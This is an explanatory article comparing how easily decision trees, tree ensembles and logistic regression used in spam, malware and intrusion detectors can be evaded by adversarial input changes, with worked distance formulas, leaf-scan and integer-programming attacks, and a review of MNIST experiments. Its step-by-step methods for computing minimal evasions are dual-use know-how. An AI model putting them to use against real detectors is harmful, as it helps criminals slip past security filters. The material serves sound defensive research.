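# Decision trees and logistic regression under adversarial perturbation

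## What is being compared, and what does an attacker do?

Decision trees and logistic regression are standard machine learning methods for sorting inputs into classes. Security software uses both to separate malicious inputs from benign ones, for example spam from ordinary mail or attack traffic from normal traffic. The software first turns each input into a list of numbers called features, such as the size of a file or the number of links in an email. A model trained on labelled examples then uses these features to classify the input as malicious or benign.

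An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker, such as a spammer or malware writer, makes to an input so that a classifier labels it benign. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces research on evading linear spam filters back to 2004. Models built from many trees got attention much later. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, knew of only one earlier paper on evading them. Since then, several studies have found trees easier to evade than linear models, and others have found the reverse.

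### Logistic regression

Logistic regression assigns a weight to each feature, multiplies each feature by its weight, and adds up the results along with a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output serves as a probability, and the model usually predicts "yes" when it exceeds 0.5.

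Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of a model that classifies film reviews using six features, including the number of positive words (weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (weight −5.0). For one short review, the weighted sum is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a 0.70 probability that the reviewer liked the film. Replacing one neutral word with a negative one lowers the sum by 5 to −4.167 and the probability to below 0.02, which changes the classification from positive to negative. The same replacement would lower the sum by 5 in any other review, because a feature's effect on the sum in a linear model does not depend on the other features' values.

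The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is above zero, so the boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where z equals zero. This boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, with more. The sigmoid's S shape affects how fast the probability changes near the boundary but does not bend the boundary.

Practitioners often rescale features before training, for instance so that each runs from 0 to 1. A file size in bytes and a count of links have no common unit, so the choice of scale determines what counts as a "small" change to each.

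### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree makes a prediction through a sequence of tests. Each test, called a split, compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example that sorts irises into three species by petal width alone. Petals up to 0.80 cm wide go to one species, those between 0.80 and 1.75 cm to another, and anything wider to the third. The prediction is the same at 1.0 cm and 1.7 cm but changes between 1.74 cm and 1.76 cm.

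When a tree uses several features, each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs and gives the same prediction throughout it. The boundary between classes is therefore a staircase of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis.

The scikit-learn manual also warns that trees are unstable, meaning that small variations in the training data can produce a completely different tree. This warning concerns training and doesn't apply to an attacker who alters an input, because the tree is already fixed when the attack happens.

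Much of the research deals with tree ensembles, which combine many trees into one model. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes the two main kinds. A random forest trains each tree on its own random resample of the training data, often considering only a random subset of features at each split, and then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the sum so far. For a two-class problem, the boosted model then applies a sigmoid to the total, as logistic regression does, but it adds up leaf values instead of weighted features.

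Results for a single tree do not carry over to an ensemble, or vice versa. In a single tree, crossing one threshold can change the prediction by moving the input to a leaf with the opposite label. In an ensemble, such as the 1,000-tree boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues tested, the same crossing affects only the trees that split at that point, and the other trees may outweigh them. But 1,000 trees also have thousands of thresholds, some of them probably close to any given input, and changing one feature can shift many trees at once. Whether the ensemble is easier or harder to fool than a single tree therefore has to be measured.

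The two also differ in how hard they are to attack exactly. With one tree, an attacker who knows the model can check every leaf. For an ensemble, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input with a chosen label is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

### Evasion, poisoning and noise

Evasion means changing an input after the model is trained so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the trained model makes errors. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by rewording a message, or poison it by adding mislabelled messages to its training set.

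Random noise, such as that from a faulty sensor, changes features in no particular direction, whereas an attacker picks the direction that does the most damage. In a weighted sum, random changes to hundreds of features largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that they all push the total the same way. High accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to evasion. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data arranged in rows and columns, the form most security features take, and excluded methods that perturb inputs at random without an adversarial aim.

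Real attackers may not search for the best possible change. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. Most attacks in the research literature are better understood as attempts to find the worst case than as examples of what criminals ordinarily do.

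### How large is a change?

Kantchelian and colleagues state the attacker's problem as a minimisation. Given an input x, the attacker must find the closest input x′ that receives a different label. The distance between the two is the evasion distance. Four ways of measuring it are the most common in the literature.

| Measure | What it measures | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features altered | A malware writer adds three permissions to an app's request list |
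| L1 | Total change, summed over all features | A spammer's effort grows with every word added or removed |
| L2 | Straight-line length: the square root of the summed squares | A phisher shifts many layout measurements slightly, because one big shift costs more than several small ones |
| L-infinity | Largest change to any one feature | A botnet operator keeps every traffic statistic within a fixed margin of its usual value |

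Suppose all features run from 0 to 1. One attacker changes two features, by 0.6 and 0.3. Another changes thirty features by 0.03 each. Both changes have the same L1 size, 0.9. By L0, the second attacker's change is fifteen times larger (30 against 2), but it is twenty times smaller by L-infinity (0.03 against 0.6) and about four times smaller by L2 (0.16 against 0.67). A model can hold up well against one kind of change and badly against the other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that an image classifier's robustness to changes spread across the whole input does not guarantee robustness to changes in a few places.

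Some of these distinctions disappear when features are yes-or-no values, as when a detector records only whether an app requests each permission. L1 then equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L-infinity is 1 for any change.

A small distance also does not guarantee that a change is possible. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application has an L0 distance of 1 but makes the applicant's case entirely different. An attacker cannot change some features, and others must change together, as total debt must when mortgage debt does. In network traffic, the byte count and packet count determine the mean packet size, so an attacker cannot set all three independently. NIST notes that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, tend to produce inputs that are impossible under such constraints.

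The list of changeable features alone can therefore determine the result of a comparison. If the largest weight in a logistic regression is on a feature the attacker cannot change, a distance computed over all features makes the model look weaker than it is. The same is true of a tree whose most important split uses such a feature.

### What does the attacker know?

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including every weight in a logistic regression or every split and threshold in a decision tree. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed this because they wanted to measure the weakness of the models themselves, not the quality of the attacker's information.

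A black-box attacker can only query the model or practise on a substitute. The amount of information each query returns makes a large difference. In a score-based attack, the model returns its probability, so an attacker who sees 0.93 fall to 0.88 knows that the last change helped. With a single tree, the score does not change until the input crosses a threshold. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed" and has to search for the boundary. A transfer attack can be prepared without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, crafts inputs against it with full knowledge of that model, and sends them to the target in the hope that they work there too. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In these, the attacker might know the features and hold similar data but not know the model's parameters.

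Estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which concerns defences that watch for runs of similar queries, reports that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Even that many could be conspicuous if every query is a suspicious file arriving at the same gateway.

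In a comparison of two models, black-box results are harder to interpret than white-box results. When a black-box attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have received no useful signal from it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on intrusion-detection systems, dismisses white-box attacks as unrealistic because outsiders cannot see inside a deployed detector, which is probably right about most attackers.

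### How do researchers score robustness?

Two scores are common. One is the evasion distance, usually reported as a median or average over many inputs. The other uses a fixed perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and is a count of the inputs that evade the model or that it still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget.

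Both scores come from the same data. As Scionis and colleagues set out, robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of inputs whose evasion distance is larger than that budget, with inputs the model already gets wrong counted at distance zero. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a curve, and the curves of two models can cross. For example, an attacker might have ten malicious files. Against model A, five have an evasion distance of 0.1 and five a distance of 0.9. Against model B, all ten have a distance of 0.4. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker gets five files past A and none past B. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker gets five past A and all ten past B. The ranking of real models can also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget on a benchmark of image classifiers, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

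Both scores also depend on how strong the attack is. Unless a method is exact, the smallest change it finds may be larger than the smallest that exists, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared software libraries' versions of nominally the same attack on image classifiers. On their measure of closeness to the best known result, one library's version scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%.

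The comparison also depends on how each model performs before an attack. The evasion rate is the share of malicious inputs classed as benign, and it normally includes those the model would have missed anyway. Suppose one detector misses 30% of malware without an attack and 40% under attack, while another goes from 2% to 35%. The second misses less malware in both conditions, but the attack raises its miss rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first. Someone choosing a product and someone studying fragility could reasonably rank the two differently, and both would need the figures from before the attack as well as those under it. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that attack success rate and robust accuracy sum to 1 only if the attacker starts from inputs that the model classified correctly.

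When Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, logistic regression had a test error of 1.5%, against 0.25% for boosted trees and 0.20% for a random forest. To account for this difference, they measured evasion distances only on 100 images that every model classified correctly. This control is sensible, but it probably favours logistic regression a little, because it removes the images that logistic regression had already misclassified.

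False positives matter as much as evasions, since a filter that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero and is useless. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. If the operator of a logistic regression lowers the cutoff for "malicious" from 0.5 to 0.1, an attacker must push z below about −2.2 instead of below zero. Every malicious input then needs a larger change to evade detection, even though the model's weights are the same. The lower cutoff also raises more false alarms on benign inputs, and NIST notes that security applications need very low rates of both kinds of error. A study that runs its tree and its logistic regression at different false-positive rates may be measuring the difference between their cutoffs more than the difference between the models.

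Between a decision tree and a logistic regression with similar clean accuracy and the same false-positive rate, the more fragile model is the one an attacker can evade with a smaller change, or more often within the same budget. Which model that is can be determined only for a specified distance measure, attack, and set of features the attacker can change.

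## How far must an input move before each model changes its answer?

Anyone who knows a logistic regression's weights or a single tree's splits can calculate exactly how far an input must move to change the model's answer (the evasion distance). This takes one division for logistic regression and a search through the leaves for a tree. Neither method works for tree ensembles, where the exact search is NP-complete.

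### Logistic regression

Suppose a model gives a malicious file the score z = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. The model stops labeling the file malicious when the attacker brings z down to zero, so |z| is the file's margin. Moving feature i by δᵢ changes z by wᵢδᵢ regardless of the other features, so the attacker needs the smallest set of changes that together lower z by the margin.

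The smallest set of changes that reaches the boundary depends on how distance is measured. Take a model with two features, weighted 3 and 4, and a file with a margin of 7. L1 adds up the changes to all features, so the attacker should change only the feature with weight 4, which lowers z the most per unit. The distance is 7 / 4 = 1.75. L-infinity counts only the largest change, so the attacker should move both features by the same amount. Moving each by 1 lowers z by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 1. Under L2, the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary and moves each feature in proportion to its weight, here by 0.84 and 1.12. The distance is 7 / √(3² + 4²) = 1.4.

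One formula covers all three cases:

evasion distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p sets how change is measured (1, 2 or infinity), and the denominator is the dual norm of the weights. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity changes, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for L2 changes, and the largest absolute weight for L1 changes. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, already used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the distance formula case by case. For L-infinity, they grow a cube around the input until it touches the boundary. The cube always touches at a corner, where every feature has moved by the full amount.

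*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives the nearest point, which is reached by moving each feature i in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. When q = 1, every feature with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount. When q = 2, the moves are proportional to the weights. As q grows, the movement concentrates in the feature with the largest weight.

An attacker with a budget of ε can lower z by at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the same dual norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves this for any nondecreasing function of the weighted sum, including the sigmoid. In the two-feature example, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lowers z by at most 3.5, so the file is still blocked. Lowering the cutoff for "malicious" from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 2.2 to the margin, which raises the L-infinity distance from 1 to about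 1.3.

The formula also shows that a confident prediction is not necessarily robust. Multiplying every weight and the bias by ten pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, but it also multiplies both the margin and the dual norm by ten, so no distance changes. For a given norm, the denominator is the same for every input, so with logistic regression, unlike with trees, a file that is twice as far from the boundary as another by L2 is also twice as far by L1 and L-infinity.

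These distances are for the worst direction. Franceschi and colleagues proved that random noise, measured by L2, must be roughly √d times as long to change the answer, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features that is about 100 times, up to a constant factor that depends on how often the noise must change the answer.

### Counting the features that change

If features could move without limit, an attacker could always evade a logistic regression by changing one feature with a nonzero weight, because a large enough move would overcome any margin. The L0 distance, which counts the features changed, is therefore informative only when each feature has a limited range.

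When features have limited ranges, the maximum gain from changing a feature is its absolute weight multiplied by how far it can move in the direction that helps the attacker. The attacker sorts the features by maximum gain and changes them in descending order until the total reaches the margin. This changes as few features as possible, because no other set of k features can gain more than the top k.

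Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this method for yes-or-no features. For an input that the model classifies as "yes", a feature's importance is its weight if the feature is present and minus its weight if it is absent. The attacker flips the features with the largest positive importance. They wanted to explain decisions, and the smallest change that would have altered the outcome is a natural explanation. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) likewise defines the robustness of a decision as the number of features in its shortest flip.

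When features are bounded, the best ones to change generally differ from one malicious sample to the next, even though the model's weights are fixed (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*). For example, the Android malware detector Drebin checks an app for each of a long list of strings, such as permission requests and system calls, and feeds the results to a linear classifier. If the malware already requests a permission that counts strongly towards "benign", an attacker gains nothing by adding it.

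*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) compared several classifiers on two malware samples. An attacker had to add more features to evade the classifiers that spread influence more evenly over the features.

Limited ranges also affect the other measures. In the two-feature example, suppose neither feature can move by more than 1. Under L1, the attacker would otherwise move only the feature with weight 4, by 1.75. Now the attacker can move it by only 1 and must get the remaining 3 points from the other feature, which raises the distance to 2. When ranges are limited, the dual-norm formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the true distance.

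### A single tree

A tree has no weights to divide by, but its leaves are boxes, and the distance from a point to a box is easy to work out. The splits on the path to a leaf set the box's lower and upper limits, lᵢ and rᵢ, for each feature i. A feature that the path never tests has no limits. The gap for a feature is the distance it must move to get inside:

- gapᵢ = 0 if lᵢ < xᵢ ≤ rᵢ
- gapᵢ = lᵢ − xᵢ if xᵢ ≤ lᵢ
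- gapᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ if xᵢ > rᵢ

The evasion distance is the smallest combined gap between the input and any leaf of the other class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues described this for L-infinity in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). Wang, Zhang and colleagues extended it to L0, L1 and L2 in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020). The extension is simple because the same point in a leaf's box is nearest under all four norms. To reach it, the attacker moves each out-of-bounds feature to its nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

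Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree. It first tests whether feature A is below 2, and if so, whether it is below 1. If A is 2 or more, the tree tests feature B instead. An input with A = 0 and B = 3 reaches a leaf with a negative score. The nearest positive leaf covers every input with A from 1 up to 2, whatever B is, so the input is 1 away from it in A and 0 away in B. Every other positive leaf requires A to be at least 2. The evasion distance is therefore 1 under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and the attacker changes one feature.

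A program can do the same for a tree of any size by keeping track of the gaps as it walks down:

1. Start at the root with every gap at zero and the best distance so far at infinity.
2. At each split, follow both branches. On the branch that the input would take anyway, leave the gaps as they are. On the other branch, raise the tested feature's gap to its distance from the threshold, unless an earlier split has already made the gap larger.
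3. Skip any branch that contradicts an earlier test, such as "below 2" after "above 5".
4. At a leaf of the other class, combine the gaps under the chosen measure. If the result beats the best distance so far, save it along with the gaps.
5. When no branches are left, the best distance is the evasion distance. The saved gaps are the attacker's instructions: which features to move, and how far.

Computing the full box for every leaf takes O(nd) time for a tree with n nodes and d features. Chen and colleagues cut this to O(n) for L-infinity by tracking only the largest gap along each path. The shortcut also works for L1 if the program keeps a running total and replaces a feature's old gap whenever a later split widens it. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 splits, so the scan visits at most 1,999 nodes per input. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a similar procedure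 that visits every leaf, and proves that it returns the smallest possible change under a general norm.

When the scan is applied to real data, reaching a threshold may not be enough. If inputs at or below 1.75 go left, an attacker who wants the input to go right has to move it slightly above 1.75. Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 for this, which is usually negligible. It matters more that many security features are whole numbers or yes-or-no values. Tree software typically puts the threshold for a yes-or-no feature at 0.5, so the calculated gap is 0.5, but the attacker can only flip the feature, which is a change of 1. A scan that ignores this makes the tree look twice as fragile as it is under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

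### Why gaps add up under L1 but not under L-infinity

Suppose an input to a decision tree has two leaves of the other class nearby. Reaching leaf P requires moving one feature by 0.3, while reaching leaf Q requires moving two features by 0.2 each. P is closer under L1, which adds the moves (0.3 against 0.4), and under L0, which counts the features moved (one against two). Q is closer under L-infinity, which takes only the largest move (0.2 against 0.3), and slightly closer under L2 (0.28 against 0.3). The attacker's best target therefore depends on the measure. Logistic regression has only one boundary to cross, so the target is the same boundary under every measure.

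An L-infinity budget limits the change to each feature separately, whereas an L1 or L2 budget limits the combined change across all features. Separate limits suit a tree's structure because, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes, changing one feature doesn't affect a split on another. Under L-infinity, it is therefore enough to check each tested feature against its own limit. Under L1 or L2, the attacker must choose which thresholds to cross. In a single tree, a scan of every leaf finds the best choice. Wang and colleagues proved that even for a sum of one-split trees, the choice is NP-complete under L1 and L2 but easy under L0 and L-infinity.

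### One example under four measures

In a hypothetical example, a logistic regression has 25 features, each with a weight of 0.2, and a malicious file has a margin of 1. Each feature can move by at most 0.5. In the tree used for comparison, the nearest leaf of the other class is 0.3 away in a single feature.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 / (25 × 0.2) = 0.2 | 0.3 |
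| L2 | 1 / √(25 × 0.2²) = 1 | 0.3 |
| L1 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 0.3 |
| L0 | 1 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 10 features | 1 feature |

The tree is harder to evade than the logistic regression only under L-infinity. L-infinity measures only the largest change to any one feature, so an attacker can move all 25 features by the same amount without making the perturbation any larger. This helps a lot against the logistic regression, which adds up 25 small effects, but not against this tree, where 24 of the moves would have no effect. Under the other measures, every feature moved adds to the size of the perturbation, so the logistic regression holds up much better.

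To match the logistic regression, the tree's nearest leaf with the opposite prediction would have to be 0.3 away from the input in each of 12 features under L2, or 17 under L1. A path through a tree can constrain only as many features as it has splits, so the path to that leaf would need at least 12 or 17 splits, respectively. For the same reason, an attack on a tree never needs to change more features than the tree has levels.

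These numbers are illustrative, and different ones could easily make either model look worse. If the tree's threshold were only 0.01 away, the tree would be easier to evade under all four measures. The logistic regression's advantage comes entirely from spreading its weight across features. If the same total weight of 5 were on one feature, the distance would be 0.2 under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and changing that one feature would be enough. The tree would then be harder to evade under those three measures and equally hard under L0. In general, a logistic regression's L1 distance is between 1 and d times its L-infinity distance, depending on how evenly it spreads its weight over d features.

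Training can concentrate a logistic regression's weight on a few features. Logistic regression software usually penalises large weights, and an L1 penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so the model relies on the rest. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that logistic regression was significantly easier to evade with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, although the two models were equally accurate. They attribute the difference to the L1 model's large weights on a few features.

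### Changing a feature's scale

All of these distances depend on the units of the features. Suppose an analyst multiplies one of the 25 features by 4, say by recording a duration in quarter-hours instead of hours. The logistic regression makes the same decisions if its weight on that feature falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the tree does too if its threshold is multiplied by 4, but the distances change. The table below assumes that the tree has one split, on the rescaled feature, and that the limit on how far the attacker can move that feature is also multiplied by 4. Each cell gives the logistic regression's distance and then the tree's.

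| Measure | Original scale | Feature × 4 | Feature ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.21 and 1.20 | 0.19 and 0.075 |
| L2 | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.02 and 1.20 | 0.93 and 0.075 |
| L1 | 5.00 and 0.30 | 5.00 and 1.20 | 4.63 and 0.075 |
| L0 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

Multiplying the feature by 4 makes the tree harder to evade than the logistic regression under L2 as well as L-infinity, and dividing it by 4 makes the tree easier to evade under every measure. Each model still classifies every file the same way in all three columns, and the attacker's task is the same. The logistic regression's distances barely change because the feature is one of 25, while the tree depends on it completely. Only L0 is unaffected by the scaling, because it counts how many features change, regardless of distance.

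Rescaling features before training can also change the trained logistic regression model. Features expressed in smaller numbers need larger weights to have the same influence, so the penalty on large weights affects them more. A tree's training depends only on the order of each feature's values, which rescaling does not change.

Distances can still mislead after every feature is scaled to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the largest network transfer in a detector's training data is 1 GB, and a tree splits on transfer size at 10 KB. After scaling, a malicious transfer of 12 KB is only 0.000002 from the threshold. This makes the tree look extremely fragile, but the attacker still has to remove a sixth of the data to cross the threshold. Features with a few enormous values are common in network traffic, and scaling them this way probably makes trees look less robust than they are.

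Choosing a scale for the features means assuming that a change of 0.1 is equally hard for the attacker in every feature, which is rarely true in security. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, give the example of a spammer, who can buy new domain names more cheaply than rent new hosting servers. Difficulty can also depend on direction, since removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. They show how this affects the choice of split using four data points and two possible splits. If the attacker can move every feature equally far in both directions, one split still classifies 75% of the points correctly under attack. Against an attacker with more realistic limits, that split classifies only 50% correctly, while the other classifies all four points correctly.

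Researchers have proposed several replacements for a uniform scale. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* allows a separate budget for each feature. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) also lets the user specify that a feature can only increase, can only decrease or cannot change at all. With equal limits on every feature, this scheme reduces to L-infinity. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), which is about helping people overturn a model's decision, measures changes in percentiles. Its cost function treats a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than one from the 50th to the 55th. The higher move halves the share of people above you, while the lower one reduces it by a tenth, so the higher move is about 6.6 times as hard on the paper's logarithmic scale. Percentiles seem more sensible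 than raw units for skewed features such as income or file size, though how common a value is may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a criminal to reach.

Both distance calculations can account for some features being harder to change than others. If each feature has a penalty per unit of change, the distance to a logistic regression's decision boundary follows from the same formula, with each weight divided by its feature's penalty. For a tree, the leaf scan multiplies each gap by the penalty before combining the gaps. A feature that the attacker cannot change has an infinite penalty, so its weight drops out of the dual norm, and the scan ignores any leaf that would require changing it.

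In the 25-weight example, suppose the attacker controls only five features. Moving all five by the maximum of 0.5 lowers the score by 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is half of what evasion requires, so the attacker cannot evade the logistic regression. The attacker can still evade a tree with one split by moving the feature it splits on by 0.3, but only if that feature is among the five.

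## Which model is easier to evade when both face the same task?

The view that trees are easier to evade than linear models comes largely from two experiments, published in 2016, on images of handwritten digits. Kantchelian and colleagues measured the smallest change that makes each model mistake one digit for another. They tested tree ensembles but no single tree. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) crafted misleading images against one model and counted how many also misled others. The only tree-based model they tested was a single decision tree.

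### Searching an ensemble for the smallest change

An attacker can find the evasion distance of a single tree by scanning its leaves. In an ensemble, an input lands in one leaf of every tree and the model adds up the leaves' values, so the attacker has to search over combinations of leaves. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) points out that T trees with L leaves each have up to L^T combinations. That is 4,096 for three trees with 16 leaves each, and a number with more than 1,200 digits for 1,000 such trees. Many combinations are impossible, because one leaf may require a pixel value above 0.6 while another requires the same pixel to be below 0.4.

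Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the search is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The task in 3-SAT is to find values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true". A puzzle with 13 clauses becomes an ensemble of 13 small trees, one per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn. The one path that makes the clause false (X false, Y true, Z false in the example) ends in a leaf with the value −13, and all other leaves have the value 1. An input that satisfies every clause therefore scores 13, while one that fails any clause scores at most −13 + 12 = −1, so finding an input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

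This result applies to the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data can be much easier to search. For these, the paper expresses the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a minimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum and some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly.

The small tree from the previous section, which tests features A and B, shows how the program works. The attacker again starts at A = 0 and B = 3, in leaf 1.

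| Leaf | Region | Score | Features to change (L0) | Distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A below 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A from 1 up to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A at least 2, B below 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | A at least 2, B at least 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The program has these parts:

1. Each distinct test has a threshold variable, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Here p₀ stands for "A below 2", p₁ for "A below 1" and p₂ for "B below 1".
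2. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ rules out contradictions, since any value below 1 is also below 2.
3. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the altered input lands there. An input lands in exactly one leaf per tree, so l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1.
4. Further constraints make the leaf match the tests. For the first test, l₁ + l₂ = p₀, because the input is in leaf 1 or 2 exactly when A is below 2. For the other two, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.
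5. The constraint −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 forces the score to change sign. In an ensemble, this sum covers the leaves of every tree.
6. The quantity to minimise is the size of the change. For L0 this is 1 − p₁ + p₂, and for the square of L2 it is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

Under L2, the best solution is p₀ = 1, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0, which puts the input in leaf 2 with an objective value of 4 − 3 = 1. Under L0, leaves 2 and 4 tie, because the attacker can reach either by changing A alone. For L-infinity, the program minimises one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the change to every feature. If several trees contain the same test, they share a threshold variable, so the solver cannot choose a combination of leaves that no single input could reach.

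The program grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but solving it can take a long time. The same paper therefore adds a faster attack for L0. This attack repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest until the label flips, but it does not always find the smallest set of features that would flip it.

### Telling 2s from 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues trained each model to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. They wanted the best version of each model rather than a fair estimate of its accuracy, so they tuned the models' settings on the test images, which makes the error rates below slightly optimistic.

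| Model | Test error | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.25% | Approximate |

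They then took 100 test images that every model had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. Logistic regression was harder to evade than either ensemble, even with the L1 penalty that weakens it.

The paper shows the distances only as box plots, but *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* repeats part of the experiment and reports an average. For a boosted model with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate, the smallest L-infinity change that fooled the model averaged 0.064 over 100 images. An attacker could therefore make the model read a typical 2 as a 6 without changing any pixel by more than about 6% of the range from black to white. The repeat did not include logistic regression, so it doesn't show how much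 larger the changes would have been for a linear model.

The L-infinity ranking is the most surprising of the four. In the worked example with 25 equal weights, L-infinity was the only measure under which the tree did better, because pushing every feature at once worked only against the logistic regression. Unlike that tree, the boosted model in this experiment adds up the outputs of 1,000 trees, which have up to 15,000 splits between them, or about 19 per pixel. Pushing every pixel at once therefore probably works against it too.

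Logistic regression made at least six times as many errors as the ensembles, so it might be harder to evade only because it is less accurate. A cruder boundary could lie further from most images. A model made of two sets of linear classifiers, one for each digit, helps test this explanation. It computes 30 weighted sums per digit and picks the digit with the largest sum. This model was exactly as accurate as the random forest but harder to evade, and the search for the smallest change that evades it was also exact. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the ensembles' fragility. The neural network and the support vector machine were also harder to evade, but this is weaker evidence because the search on those models was approximate and could have missed the smallest change.

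### Retraining the trees on their own mistakes

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to strengthen the boosted trees with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they ran the fast attack on the current ensemble, once for every training image. The attack could alter up to 28 pixels, which is too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. They added the altered images, with the correct labels, to that round's training data, doubling its size. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The trees had to be six levels deep instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate, but the final error of 0.20% was slightly lower than before.

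The new ensemble was harder to evade than any other model in the study under L0, but easier to evade than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Each altered training image had a few pixels changed by any amount, so these images included few examples of the faint, widespread changes that L-infinity allows.

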